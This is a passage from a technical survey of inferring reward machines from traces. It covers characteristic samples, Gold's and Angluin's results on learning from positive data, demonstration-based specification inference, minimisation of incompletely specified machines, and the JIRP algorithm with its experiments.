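The argument for the general case follows the table. As long as the learner has made no mistake, its kept nodes are access traces of different nodes of the true machine, and every candidate is a one-event extension of a kept node. If a candidate and a kept node lead to different nodes of the true machine, the sample contains a continuation that separates them, so the merger fails. If they lead to the same node, the true machine gives the same rewards after both, so no correct data can make the merger fail. The learner therefore makes every decision correctly, and further correct traces cannot change any of them. The access traces must come first in the learner's own order because the learner keeps the first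 candidate that reaches a new node.

A learner can also build the right machine from a sample that isn't characteristic. From the single trace d p p d d p p d, which earns a reward only on its fourth event, the same learner rebuilds the delivery machine exactly. If we add the trace p d, with its correct rewards 0 and 1, the learner builds the wrong machine. It now considers p d before p p, while nothing yet follows p d in the tree, and merges p d with ε without conflict. The resulting machine gives a reward for a second delivery, and it has four nodes although a three-node machine fits both traces.

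If the learner tried p before d, it would recover the delivery machine from both samples. Whether a sample is characteristic therefore depends partly on the order of mergers. *Polynomial characteristic sets for DFA identification* (2012) studies how this order affects the data a learner needs and proves a sufficient condition for a characteristic sample of polynomial size to exist.

### More than two outputs

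Giantamidis and Tripakis extended state merging to Moore machines, which attach an output to each node instead of each transition. A reward machine becomes a Moore machine if the outputs appear one step later, although this can require extra nodes. The delivery machine needs four nodes, because the moment just after a paid delivery needs its own. Giantamidis and Tripakis caution that a learner for one kind of machine doesn't work unchanged on traces from the other. The learner in the previous subsection avoids the conversion by comparing rewards on transitions.

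Giantamidis and Tripakis's algorithm, MooreMI, writes each output in binary and maintains one accept-or-reject automaton per bit. It merges the same states in all the automata or in none, so they keep the same states and transitions and can be combined into one machine at the end. They prove that MooreMI recovers the minimal machine up to renaming from any sample that satisfies their condition. They also test a simpler method that runs RPNI separately for each bit and then combines the results.

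The test used random machines with 25 inputs and 25 outputs. Both methods received the same samples, which contained enough information to fix the machines but were characteristic only for MooreMI. MooreMI recovered all five 50-node machines, in about a third of a second on average, and all five 150-node machines, in about 2.5 seconds. The separate method ran out of time on one of the 50-node machines and all of the 150-node machines. The machines it did return had 8,925 nodes on average, and none of them reproduced a single test trace in full.

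The samples in this experiment were also much smaller than the upper bound of Giantamidis and Tripakis. For machines with 50 nodes, they averaged 1,305 traces, slightly more than the 1,250 transitions in such a machine, while the bound is 63,801. Random machines with 25 outputs are easy to sample because two nodes usually have different outputs immediately. Reward machines for tasks tend to be harder because most of their transitions give a reward of 0, and only a longer continuation distinguishes two nodes.

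Giantamidis and Tripakis contrast these running times with earlier work by others that required a smallest machine. In that work, learning an 18-state machine took more than 29 hours, most of it spent proving that no smaller machine would fit.

### Recognising a characteristic sample

The construction starts from the machine that the learner is supposed to find. *The Value of Finite Observation in Positive-Data Learning of Multiple Context-Free Languages* (2026) states explicitly that, for grammars, the target is used to prove that a finite characteristic sample exists and is never given to the learner. For some classes, knowing the target isn't enough to construct such a sample. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) describes a class of languages in which every member has a characteristic sample of at most two examples, but no algorithm can construct such samples for all members. The four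 steps above always work for a known reward machine, but the learner still has to judge its data without knowing the target.

A learner can't tell from the data alone whether its sample is characteristic. The four-node machine whose contract renews two events after a rewarded delivery gives the same rewards as the delivery machine on all eight traces, because the two first differ on the sixth event. The eight traces are characteristic if the delivery machine is the true one. If the renewing machine is the true one, the learner receives the same data and wrongly returns the delivery machine. An observer who knows that the true machine has at most three nodes can rule out the renewing machine, but a limit of four nodes isn't enough.

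Collecting more data doesn't guarantee a characteristic sample either. *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages* (2022) notes that the polynomial-data requirement is not a worst-case measure, since a learner may return a wrong hypothesis from arbitrarily large samples. In the delivery task, an observer could watch a million different episodes in which the courier never picks up a second parcel after a delivery, and the two-node machine that gives a reward for every round would fit all of them. In Gold's model, the sample eventually becomes characteristic because every event sequence appears at some point.

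### Finding the sample by chance

The traces also have to be collected, and an agent that explores at random may take a very long time to produce a small set of informative ones.

Suppose there are two events and the machine gives a reward of 1 for one particular sequence w of ten events at the start of an episode, and 0 otherwise. The minimal machine has eleven nodes. Ten record the number of correct events, from zero to nine, and one covers everything after a mistake or a success. By the bound above, there is a characteristic sample of at most 230 traces. But an agent that chooses each event by flipping a fair coin produces w with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, per episode. After 1,024 episodes it still has a 37 per cent chance of never having seen a reward, and it needs roughly 3,070 episodes to bring this below 5 per cent. Until w occurs, every reward is 0, and a machine with a single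 node fits the data.

Choosing the traces deliberately makes little difference at this stage. Each failed attempt rules out only one sequence, so a systematic search still has to try about 512 sequences on average. A small reward for each correct event would help, as would a hint from someone who knew the task.

Being able to choose the events helps the observer far more after the first reward than before it. The observer doesn't yet know whether the machine gives another reward if w occurs again immediately. The machine that rewards w only once and the machine that restarts after each reward differ only on traces that begin with ww. A random agent produces such a trace with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, whereas an observer who can choose the events needs only one attempt.

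Guarantees for agents that infer a reward machine while exploring hold only under assumptions that rule out this difficulty. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* that their algorithm asymptotically infers a machine equivalent to the true one. They assume that the agent explores sufficiently well and that each episode is longer than a constant that depends on the sizes of the environment and the unknown machine. In the example with w, an agent whose episodes end after ten events would never learn whether a second success is rewarded, however many episodes it ran.

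## Only successful demonstrations are seen

People often teach a task by demonstrating it. A trainee courier may watch a colleague complete hundreds of deliveries and never see a failed attempt. Suppose the machine gives only rewards of 0 and 1, and the learner sees only event sequences whose last event earned a 1. The task is then the set of all such sequences, and recovering this set is the same as recovering the machine up to input-output equivalence.

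In the delivery task, a success is any number of d's, then at least one p, then a d. Some simpler machines count all of these sequences as successes too:

| Task | Nodes | Successes | Successes among the 32 sequences of length five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 3 | some d's or none, at least one p, then d | 4 |
| Every round | 2 | anything that ends in p d | 8 |
| Deliver | 1 | anything that ends in d | 16 |
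| Anything | 1 | every sequence | 32 |

Every demonstration of "pick up, then deliver" is also a demonstration of "deliver", so no further success can rule out the broader task. With labelled rewards, the trace p d p d ended with a reward of 0, which ruled out the every-round machine. A learner who sees only successes never sees that trace, because the final reward of 0 means it isn't a success.

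### Gold's theorem

Gold proved that the problem of learning from successes alone has no general solution. A language here is a set of sequences, so each task is a language. The learner sees a text, which is an endless sequence of examples that contains only successes, each at least once and in any order. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) states Gold's theorem that no learner can identify in the limit, from text, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

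The proof uses a game between the learner and a presenter. Suppose the learner can identify every finite task, and let w₁, w₂, w₃, … be the successes of some infinite task.

1. The presenter shows w₁ over and over. If this went on for ever, it would be a text for the task {w₁}, so at some point the learner must guess {w₁}.
2. The presenter then switches to w₂ and repeats it. This could be a text for {w₁, w₂}, so the learner must eventually guess {w₁, w₂}.
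3. The presenter switches to w₃, and so on without end.

Every wᵢ appears, so the whole presentation is a valid text for the infinite task. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often, and each of the guesses above was wrong. A learner that can identify every finite task therefore fails on the infinite one for at least one order of presentation. More computing power doesn't help, because the argument doesn't assume any limit on it.

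Reward machines fall under the theorem because a machine with enough nodes can reward exactly the sequences on any finite list, and the delivery task has infinitely many successes. The finite tasks alone would be easy to learn, because the learner can guess the set of successes it has seen so far, as Lange and colleagues point out. Adding a single infinite task makes the class unlearnable.

The game also works with contracts more ordinary than one that rewards exactly seventeen listed sequences. Suppose the possible contracts are "pick up, then deliver, within n events" for every n, together with the same task without a deadline. The presenter shows deliveries of at most two events until the learner guesses a deadline of two, then allows three events, and so on. Either the learner extends the deadline forever and never identifies the task without one, or it eventually decides there is no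 deadline. In the second case, it would be wrong about some contract with a long deadline, and no successful demonstration would correct it.

The point at which the demonstrator stops also matters. If she always stops at the first reward, then no earlier step in the demonstration was rewarded. The demonstration d p d then rules out "deliver", which would have rewarded the first d. However, the delivery machine and the every-round machine give their first reward on exactly the same sequences, so these demonstrations can never separate them. The deadline game also still works, because no successful sequence for the delivery task is the beginning of another.

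### Tell-tale sets

In 1980, Dana Angluin characterised the classes of tasks that can be identified in the limit from successful demonstrations alone. Her condition requires every task L in the class to have a tell-tale, which is a finite set T of L's successes such that no task in the class contains T and is strictly smaller than L. Once the learner has seen T, guessing L cannot over-generalise.

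If some task L has no tell-tale, the presenter wins a variant of the same game. For any finite set of successes the presenter has shown, the class contains a smaller task L′ that fits them. The presenter shows successes of L′ until the learner guesses L′, then adds the next unseen success of L and repeats with another smaller task. This produces a text for L on which the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

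Conversely, suppose every task has a tell-tale. The learner lists the tasks and always guesses the first one that contains all the data and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. It eventually rules out any earlier task that lacks some success of the true task, because that success appears in the data. If an earlier task is strictly larger than the true task, its tell-tale never appears in full, because otherwise the true task would be a smaller task containing that tell-tale, which the definition of a tell-tale forbids. So the learner eventually settles on the true task. If the learner must be an algorithm, Angluin's theorem also requires a procedure that lists the members of a tell-tale for each task.

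Three of the four tasks in the table have a single sequence as a tell-tale: p for "anything", d for "deliver", and p d p d for "every round". The fourth, the delivery task, doesn't need one because no task in the table is smaller. A learner restricted to these four therefore guesses the delivery task until a demonstration falls outside it. In the class of deadlines, the task without a deadline has no tell-tale, because any finite set of demonstrations has a longest member, and the contract with that length as its deadline fits them all.

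Every task in a class has a tell-tale if each sequence is a success for only finitely many tasks in the class, a property Angluin called finite thickness. Lange and colleagues illustrate it with tasks written as a fixed order of events in which some blocks may repeat, with no "either/or". If every repeatable block has to occur at least once, the class is learnable, because a demonstration of five events can only come from a description with at most five event symbols, which leaves finitely many tasks. If blocks may also be skipped, a demonstration gives no direct evidence about the blocks the demonstrator skipped, and Angluin showed that the class is not learnable when there are at least two different events.

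The delivery task belongs only to the second class, because the early d's are optional. A learner that assumed the first class could detect its error, since every success of a task in that class starts with the same event and so no task in it fits both p d and d p d. If the learner instead assumed the four tasks in the table and the true contract had a deadline of ten events, it would settle on the delivery task and expect a reward for late deliveries, and no demonstration would ever contradict it.

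### A known bound on the nodes

A limit on the number of nodes makes the class finite. With three nodes and two events, a machine has six moves, each with three possible destinations and two possible rewards, so there are 6⁶ = 46,656 descriptions, many of which give the same task. Every task L in a finite class has a tell-tale, which can be formed by taking, for each smaller task in the class, one success of L that the smaller task lacks.

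The learner can identify the true task without computing tell-tales by always guessing a task that fits the data and has no smaller fitting task inside it. Each task in the class that doesn't contain the true task lacks one of the true task's successes, and is ruled out when that success eventually appears. After finitely many demonstrations, only the true task and the tasks that contain it still fit. The true task is then the only one with no smaller fitting task inside it, so the learner guesses it from then on.

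The demonstrations also need only be of limited length. When the two machines run side by side, they occupy a pair of nodes at each step. Each machine has at most N nodes, so there are at most N² pairs. If one task has a success that the other lacks, the shortest such success therefore has at most N² events. For N = 3 the limit is nine events, and the delivery task has 36 successes of that length or less. Once all 36 have appeared, the learner has the right task.

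Far fewer demonstrations are needed to prevent over-generalising. The sequences p d, d p d and p p d are a tell-tale for the delivery task among tasks with at most three nodes. A machine that rewards these three, and nothing outside the delivery task, must be at different nodes after ε, p and p d. The second demonstration then forces d to lead from the start node back to itself, and the third does the same for p after a pickup. After p d the machine must never give another reward, which fixes the remaining moves. But the learner can still be wrong in other ways. A machine that rewards a d in second or third place in each block of three events also fits all three demonstrations, and a further demonstration, p p p d, is needed to rule it out.

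The learner can't know when it has finished, even though it knows N. With labelled rewards, it could stop after trying all traces of length 2N − 1. With only successful demonstrations, a missing sequence may be one that fails or one that nobody has shown yet, and a machine that rewards every sequence fits any set of demonstrations.

If the bound is too low, the error can be permanent. With N = 2, the learner infers the every-round machine from the demonstrations of the delivery task, because every task with at most two nodes that contains all the demonstrations also counts every sequence ending in p d as a success. An agent trained on this machine would keep fetching parcels after the job was done. A bound that is too high does less harm but delays generalisation. With N = 5, the smallest task that fits p d, d p d and p p d contains only those three sequences, so the learner would reject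 a courier who pressed p three times before delivering.

### A model of the demonstrator

In Gold's model, the presenter may show the successes in any order, including the most misleading one. Real demonstrators choose their behaviour for reasons. A courier paid only for reaching the door, for example, would be unlikely to go to the depot first every time. If the learner knows how demonstrators behave, it can use the frequency of a behaviour as evidence about the reward.

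Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a formula. For each candidate task, let q be the demonstrator's success rate and q₀ the success rate of an agent that acts at random. Of all behaviours with success rate q, they assume the one that is otherwise as random as possible (the maximum-entropy distribution). A demonstration ξ that random actions produce with probability P₀(ξ) then has probability

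P(ξ) = P₀(ξ) · q / q₀ if ξ is a success, and P₀(ξ) · (1 − q) / (1 − q₀) if it is a failure.

They estimate q as the fraction of the n demonstrations that succeed at the candidate task. Leaving out a factor that is the same for all tasks, the log-likelihood is

n · [ q ln(q / q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)) ].

Suppose each delivery demonstration has five events and counts as a success if its last event earns the reward. In the two-place environment, random moves produce all 32 sequences equally often, so q₀ is 1/8 for the delivery task and 1/2 for "deliver". Ten demonstrations that all include the pickup fit both tasks, but they are about a million (4¹⁰) times as likely under the delivery task as under "deliver". A courier who only had to end at the door would probably have skipped the pickup at least once.

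The formula can't distinguish a task from its opposite, since a demonstrator who always succeeds at one always fails at the other. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore give probability zero to any task at which the demonstrator does worse than random. If the demonstrator does worse than random at the true task, the learner can never identify that task.

A demonstrator with fixed habits causes a subtler error. Suppose the contract pays for any arrival at the door, but the courier habitually stops at the depot. The learner infers that the pickup is required, and further demonstrations make it more confident. A single demonstration d d d d d would correct a learner that uses tell-tales or a bound on the nodes, because such a learner accepts every demonstration as a success. Under the formula, 99 demonstrations with a pickup and one without still favour the delivery task by a factor of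 more than 10⁵⁶, so the learner treats the exception as a slip. This tolerance is useful when demonstrators do slip, but here it keeps the learner from correcting its error.

The formula also favours narrow tasks. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that among nested tasks that fit the same demonstrations, the smallest scores best. On its own, this would favour the finite lists from Gold's theorem, so something else has to exclude them. For example, if only three of the four possible five-event deliveries have appeared in ten demonstrations, a contract that pays for exactly those three is about 18 times as likely as the true one.

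In the experiment, a restricted list of candidates serves that purpose. A robot in a grid already knows that it must reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. An operator wants to add the rule that, after stepping in water, the robot must visit a drying tile before recharging. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules generated by a small grammar, the algorithm picked exactly this rule in about 95 seconds. It had to compute the random success rate for only 172 candidates because it could skip any that contained a smaller one fitting the same demonstrations. The result shows that the algorithm can pick the right rule from a reasonable list, but this list already included the operator's rule.

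### Chance in the environment, and no list of candidates

The formula works poorly in stochastic environments, because the maximum-entropy distribution lets the agent's choices depend on random outcomes that haven't happened yet. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces this distribution with the policy from a soft Bellman equation, in which each choice depends only on the past. The reward comes at the end of the episode, and its size is set so that the policy succeeds as often as the demonstrator.

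This was tested on six unlabelled demonstrations in a similar grid, where the agent slips with probability 1/32 at each step. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The table gives the log-likelihood of all six demonstrations relative to an agent with no task, which acts at random.

| Candidate task | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Recharge, avoid lava, dry off first (the true task) | 27 |
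| Recharge, dry off first | 15 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, avoid lava | 4 |
| Avoid lava, dry off first | −2 |
| Dry off first | −10 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |

The true task scores 12 units above the runner-up, a factor of about 160,000, despite the failed demonstration. The broad task "recharge" scores far lower, because an agent that only had to recharge would have had no reason to take the detours. In a separate test with a single failed demonstration, the new model ranked the true task first and the older formula ranked it last. Both tests compared only a few tasks. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to find candidate tasks and how to set their prior probabilities, though they consider good priors essential to avoid overfitting.

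*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addresses both questions by searching through finite automata directly, with a prior that favours those with short descriptions. The algorithm generates its own examples of failure because the demonstrations contain none. It starts with a candidate automaton and looks for steps in the demonstrations that would be surprising if the candidate were right. For example, if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, it would be odd for a wet agent to walk to a drying tile when it could take a shorter route to the charger. The algorithm therefore labels the shorter route a failure, finds small automata that agree with all the labels so far, and repeats. Some of these labels are wrong, so the search sometimes rejects a new candidate or returns to an earlier set of labels.

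The algorithm learned the drying rule from two complete demonstrations. When it started with the rules for recharging and lava, a single unfinished demonstration was enough, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. The short-description prior excludes long lists of sequences, but if the true task is complicated, the learner will choose a simpler one until the demonstrations outweigh the prior. The experiments also collapsed repeated tile colours into one, which favours automata that don't count. In the courier example, this would turn p p d into p d, so a contract that requires two pickups in a row would look like one that requires a single pickup.

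The learned automata differed from the true one mainly in how they treated sequences after the agent reached a certain tile. With a planning horizon of 15 steps, that tile was effectively a dead end in this grid, so many rival automata scored exactly the same. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in an environment, only a strong prior or outside information can separate them. For example, a learner can't discover that lava is forbidden from demonstrations in a grid without lava.

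## The environment cannot produce every event sequence

Suppose the observer again sees rewards, for failures as well as successes, but can no longer choose the events. The events come from an agent moving through a building whose layout makes some sequences impossible.

### A corridor, and then a door

In the corridor version of the delivery task, the courier enters through a hall, then walks to the depot and on to the delivery point, where the episode ends. She can't turn round or wait. The hall emits a neutral event h, which does not change the delivery machine's state and gives a reward of 0. The only attainable sequences are h, h p and h p d, and a single episode reveals all their rewards: 0, 0 and 1.

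A one-node machine that assigns reward 1 to d and 0 to h and p gives exactly these rewards. It is therefore equivalent to the three-node delivery machine on attainable traces, and it is the only one-node machine that is. An observer who looks for the smallest machine that fits will choose it after one episode, and no later episode in this corridor can contradict it.

Suppose a new door connects the hall directly to the delivery point, making the sequence h d attainable. The delivery machine gives a reward of 0 for that d because the courier has nothing to deliver, while the one-node machine gives 1. An agent trained on the one-node machine will always use the door and arrive empty-handed, because discounting favours getting the same reward one step sooner than by way of the depot.

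Knowing the number of nodes would not have prevented this. With exactly three nodes, three events and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 6⁹ = 10,077,696 descriptions of machines. The episode h p d tests three of the nine moves, so one description in eight fits it, or 1,259,712. In two thirds of the descriptions that fit, d gives a reward of 1 right after h. In a third of those that fit, p leaves the machine at the node it reached after h, so d must give 1 there. In the rest, the episode doesn't test the reward for d right after h, and half of them set it to 1.

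The difference in size between the two machines can be arbitrarily large. If ten stations stand in a row and the contract pays the courier at the last one only if she has passed the other nine in order, the true machine needs at least ten nodes to record her progress. But if the corridor allows no other order, a machine with one node fits every attainable trace.

### Four smallest machines for one environment

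The smallest machine in the corridor example was wrong about the door, but it was unique. The smallest machine is always unique when the observer can try every sequence, but it may not be when some sequences cannot occur.

In one example environment, the first event is x, y or z, and its reward is always 0. If it is y, the episode ends there. If it is x or z, the event t follows, with reward 0 after x and 1 after z, and then the episode ends. So t never comes first and never follows y. The five attainable sequences are x, y, z, x t and z t, and three episodes are enough to observe them all.

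One node is too few, because t pays differently after x and after z. Two nodes are enough. Let A be a node where t pays 0 and B a node where t pays 1. Then x must lead from the start to A, and z must lead from the start to B. The start node itself can be A or B, and y can lead to either. To keep the number of machines small, let x, y and z always pay 0 and have the same destinations from both nodes, and let t leave the node unchanged. Four machines remain:

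| Start node | y leads to | Reward for t at the start | Reward for t after y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 0 | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 |

All four machines output the correct rewards on the five attainable sequences, and no smaller machine does. Renaming states cannot turn one into another, because they give different rewards for t as the first event or for t after y. If the environment could also produce t as the first event and t after y, the rewards on those two traces would rule out all but one of the four.

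Without the convention about the remaining moves, 1,024 two-node machines with rewards of 0 and 1 fit the data, 256 for each row of the table. No two of them are input-output equivalent. An observer who has seen every attainable trace and knows that the true machine has two nodes still can't tell which of them it is.

### Compatible histories

Uniqueness held for complete data because histories fell into classes, with two histories in the same class when every continuation produced the same rewards after both. When some continuations cannot occur, the observer can compare two histories only on the continuations that can follow both. Two attainable histories are *compatible* if each of these shared continuations produces the same rewards after both.

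In the example, x and z are incompatible because t distinguishes them. Nothing can follow y, so y is compatible with both. Compatibility is therefore not transitive and does not sort histories into classes. The empty history is also compatible with both x and z, because it must be followed by x, y or z, and none of these can follow x or z.

The earlier argument relies on the inference that if σ and τ earn the same reward on a continuation w, and τ and υ do too, then σ and υ earn the same reward on w. This inference fails when τw is unattainable, because the data then contain no reward for w after τ.

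A machine's nodes sort all the histories into groups, and the histories in each group must be compatible with one another. In the example, x goes in one group and z in the other. The empty history and y can each go in either group, which gives the four rows of the table. In the corridor, no event can follow two different histories, so all the histories are compatible and fit in a single group.

### Incompletely specified machines

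Circuit designers faced this problem long before anyone inferred reward machines. They often wanted the smallest circuit for an incompletely specified machine, one whose specification leaves some outputs or next states open. Ginsburg's *A Synthesis Technique for Minimal State Sequential Machines* (1959) gives a method that always finds a smallest machine for a given finite set of input-output sequences.

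In *Optimal State Reductions of Automata with Partially Specified Behaviors*, Moreira, Pighizzini and Reis consider an automaton that receives its input from a program that writes only well-formed strings. If the program writes decimal numbers, for example, it never produces 00123, so it doesn't matter whether the automaton accepts that string. In their four-state example, each state is compatible with exactly two others, so the states can be paired in two ways. Each pairing gives a different smallest automaton with two states.

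Mutual compatibility within each group is not quite enough. Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines*, state the conditions for a valid choice of groups:

- every state of the original machine belongs to at least one group;
- for each input, the states that follow the members of a group all lie together in some group;
- for each input, the members of a group share at least one permitted output.

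The second condition is closure. Without it, the reduced machine's next group would not be determined. Closure also means that a list of compatible pairs does not determine the size of the smallest machine. Moreira and colleagues show this with a second, nondeterministic automaton that has the same compatible pairs as their first example but needs four states instead of two. The automaton can reach each of the four compatible pairs on some input string, so each pair needs its own state.

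The third condition follows from pairwise compatibility when every specified output is a single value, as rewards are here. It needs a separate check if the observer knows some rewards only approximately. Suppose the observer knows that the reward for an event is 1 or 2 at one node, 2 or 3 at another, and 1 or 3 at a third. Any two of these nodes could give the same reward, but all three could not.

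Renkin and colleagues find a smallest machine with a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment satisfying a set of logical constraints. They use it to check whether one group is enough, then two, and so on. In their worked example, three groups cover seven states. Two of the states permit any output and fit in several groups, much as y does above, so more than one grouping is valid.

The closest classical counterpart to a reward machine in a restricted environment is a chain of two Mealy machines, in which the outputs of the "head" are the only inputs to the "tail". Larrauri and Bloem (2021) study such chains in *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy machines*. They observe that one tail can replace another exactly when both give the same outputs on every sequence the head can produce. If the environment is the head, with the agent's actions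 and the chance outcomes as its inputs, and the reward machine is the tail, this condition is equivalence on attainable traces.

Their setting also shows that finding the smallest machine is hard even when someone knows both the environment and the true rewards. The first exact method, by Kim and Newborn, tracks the tail's state together with the set of states the head might be in, because one output sequence can leave the head in several states. For a head with h states and a tail with k, the resulting incompletely specified machine can have about 2ʰ · k states, and reducing it can take time exponential in that number. Larrauri and Bloem track the possible head states as separate branches instead, which keeps the machine to about h · k states, so only the reduction step is exponential. Complete machines can be minimised efficiently, but Pfleeger (1973), in *State Reduction in Incompletely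 Specified Finite-State Machines*, proved that deciding whether an incompletely specified machine can be reduced to a given number of states is NP-complete (the paper's term is "polynomial complete").

Some patterns of gaps are easier to handle than others. *Minimum-State Sequential Circuits for a Restricted Class of Incompletely Specified Flow Tables* (1962) considers relay circuits in which every gap arises because the inputs can change only in certain ways. More efficient procedures exist for these circuits because the search needs to consider only the largest possible groups of compatible states.

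A finite sample of traces is an incompletely specified machine shaped like a tree. In *Limits of Exact Algorithms for Inference of Minimum Size Finite State Machines*, Oliveira and Edwards find the smallest machine consistent with a sample by building a loop-free machine from the sample and reducing it. Pena and Oliveira (1999), in *A new algorithm for exact reduction of incompletely specified finite state machines*, instead use techniques for identifying machines to reduce specifications. Both kinds of algorithm treat sequences that nobody has tried yet and sequences that can never occur as the same kind of gap, although more data will fill only the gaps left by untried sequences.

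When a circuit designer leaves an output open, any value satisfies the specification, and this freedom is useful because it allows a smaller circuit. In contrast, the contract behind a reward machine may well specify a definite reward for a courier who arrives without a parcel, even though this never happens in the corridor.

### Learning the machine while acting

Xu and colleagues proposed an algorithm for an agent that has to learn the reward machine and a good policy at the same time. Xu and colleagues call it joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), and its main loop is short:

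1. The agent keeps a hypothesis machine and runs an episode, using the current node to choose its actions.
2. It compares the rewards it received with those the hypothesis would have paid. If they agree, it keeps the hypothesis.
3. If they differ, it stores the trace as a counterexample and looks for a smallest machine consistent with all the counterexamples so far.

The agent learns its policy by Q-learning, which estimates the discounted future reward of each action in each state, and keeps a separate table of estimates for each node. A single step in the environment updates all the tables, because the hypothesis specifies the reward each other node would have given for the same event. The algorithm finds a smallest machine with a SAT solver, raising the number of nodes until a consistent machine exists, much as Renkin and colleagues do with groups.

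In the corridor, the algorithm's first useful counterexample is h p d with rewards 0, 0 and 1, if the initial hypothesis doesn't already fit it. The one-node machine then fits every trace the corridor can produce, so the algorithm never changes it again.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently long episodes, the algorithm almost surely (with probability 1) ends up with an optimal policy and a machine that gives the same reward as the true one on every attainable event sequence. They make no claim about other sequences. They note that several machines can encode the same reward in an environment and differ on sequences it does not permit. For ease of exposition they assume that only one such machine exists, but add that the algorithm also works without this assumption. That is correct for the theorem as stated, since any of the four machines for x, y, z and t would satisfy it.

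The proof resembles the argument for the smallest-machine learner in Gold's model, except that the agent has to produce the data itself. The learner has only finitely many machines to rule out, so its hypothesis must eventually stop changing. If the final hypothesis were wrong on some attainable sequence, it would also be wrong on one short enough to fit in an episode. Because the agent takes a random action with some fixed probability at each step, it would almost surely produce that sequence eventually, and the hypothesis would change again.

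"Short enough" is where the episode length comes in. For an environment with n states and a true machine with m nodes, the theorem requires episodes of at least

2ⁿ⁺¹(m + 1) − 1

steps. The exponential comes from turning the environment into a deterministic automaton that reads events. Because several states can emit the same event, this automaton has to keep track of the set of states the agent might be in, and there are up to 2ⁿ such sets. Adding a reward machine, with one extra node for rewards that don't match, gives up to 2ⁿ(m + 1) nodes. The earlier length bound, the sum of the two sizes minus one, then applies to the automata for the true machine and the hypothesis.

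For an office on a 9 by 12 grid, with one state per cell, this requires more than 10³³ steps per episode even if the true machine has a single node. The proof doesn't need so many, because the side-by-side count used for successful demonstrations also works here if the environment runs alongside the two machines. There are at most n · m² combinations of one state and two nodes, so a shortest run that ends with different rewards has at most n · m² steps. The rest of the argument for the learned machine is unchanged. For the office, the requirement falls to 972 steps per episode with three nodes and 2,700 with five.

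### What the experiments measure

Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm in three settings. In the first, a car must reach a destination, stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections when it comes from an ordinary road but not when it comes from a priority road. The second and third are grid worlds with four tasks each, such as fetching coffee and taking it to the office, or gathering wood and iron and then more wood before using a factory to build a bridge. In both grids, the agent slips to each of the two adjacent cells with probability 0.05.

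The method was compared with Q-learning that has an added record of which events have occurred so far, and with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one controller picks subtasks and others carry them out. The results come from ten independent runs and are averaged over the tasks in each setting.

| Setting | Steps per episode | Joint inference | The two other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
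| Car | 100 | optimal within 100,000 training steps | near zero reward after 2,000,000 |
| Office, 9 × 12 cells | 1,000 | optimal within 150,000 | 60% of optimal within 200,000 |
| Minecraft, 21 × 21 cells | 400 | optimal within 400,000 | 50% of optimal within 600,000 |

(For Minecraft, the paper's introduction gives 60 per cent instead of 50.)

These differences are large, but the first comparison method is at a disadvantage because it records only which events have occurred, not in what order or how many times. In one office task, the agent must go to the office, fetch coffee, return to the office and then collect the mail. After the first two steps, the record already contains both the office and the coffee, so returning to the office doesn't change it. A method that can represent order and repetition should do better on this task.

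The experiments also don't test the theorem directly. To save time, the agent looks for a new machine only every 30 or 100 episodes, and it carries over its estimates from old nodes to equivalent new ones. Xu and colleagues prove that these two changes preserve the guarantee. But they also replace the search for a smallest machine with state merging, based on RPNI, for which the guarantee fails, though they report that the policies usually still converge to optimal ones. The episodes were also shorter than the theorem requires. Even by the count of combinations, a three-node task in the Minecraft grid could need up to 3,969 steps, and the agent had 400, though a task can easily need fewer than the maximum.

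Once no further merger is possible, state merging sends any missing move to an extra node where the reward is arbitrary but fixed. The mergers themselves can also assign a reward to a sequence that never occurs, and that reward can depend on something as irrelevant as the names of the events. With the traces x t, y and z t from the earlier example, a learner that considers candidates in alphabetical order merges x and y with the start node and must then keep z apart. Its machine gives reward 0 for t at the start and after y. If the order is reversed, the learner merges z and y with the start node and keeps x apart, and its machine gives reward 1 in both cases.

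A dropped precondition couldn't have lowered any score in the table. The experiments measure the reward the agent earns in the environment where it learned, and machines that are equivalent on attainable traces give the same rewards there. Xu and colleagues could check this equivalence for the car because they had written the true machine. They did not test whether a machine learned on one map gives the right rewards on another.

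### Whether to prefer the smallest machine

Xu and colleagues describe the preference for a smallest consistent machine as a form of Occam's razor and call it crucial for convergence, but convergence doesn't require a preference for small machines in particular. As with complete data, a learner that goes through a list of machines in another fixed order also converges, provided it eventually sees every attainable sequence. If that order put the three-node delivery machine ahead of the one-node machine, the learner would settle on the right machine in the corridor. A learner can converge on the attainable traces whatever rewards its machine assigns to sequences the environment cannot produce.

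A better reason to prefer a small machine is that it can generalise within the environment. Suppose the courier in the corridor may wait in the hall or at the depot for as long as she likes. There are then infinitely many attainable sequences, and the one-node machine, learned from a single episode without any waiting, is right about all of them. A machine that only stored the sequences it had seen could not predict the rewards for a new one. If a small machine generalises wrongly within the environment, as the two-node machine did when it gave a reward for a second delivery, some attainable trace will reveal the mistake, so the learner can risk generalising boldly.

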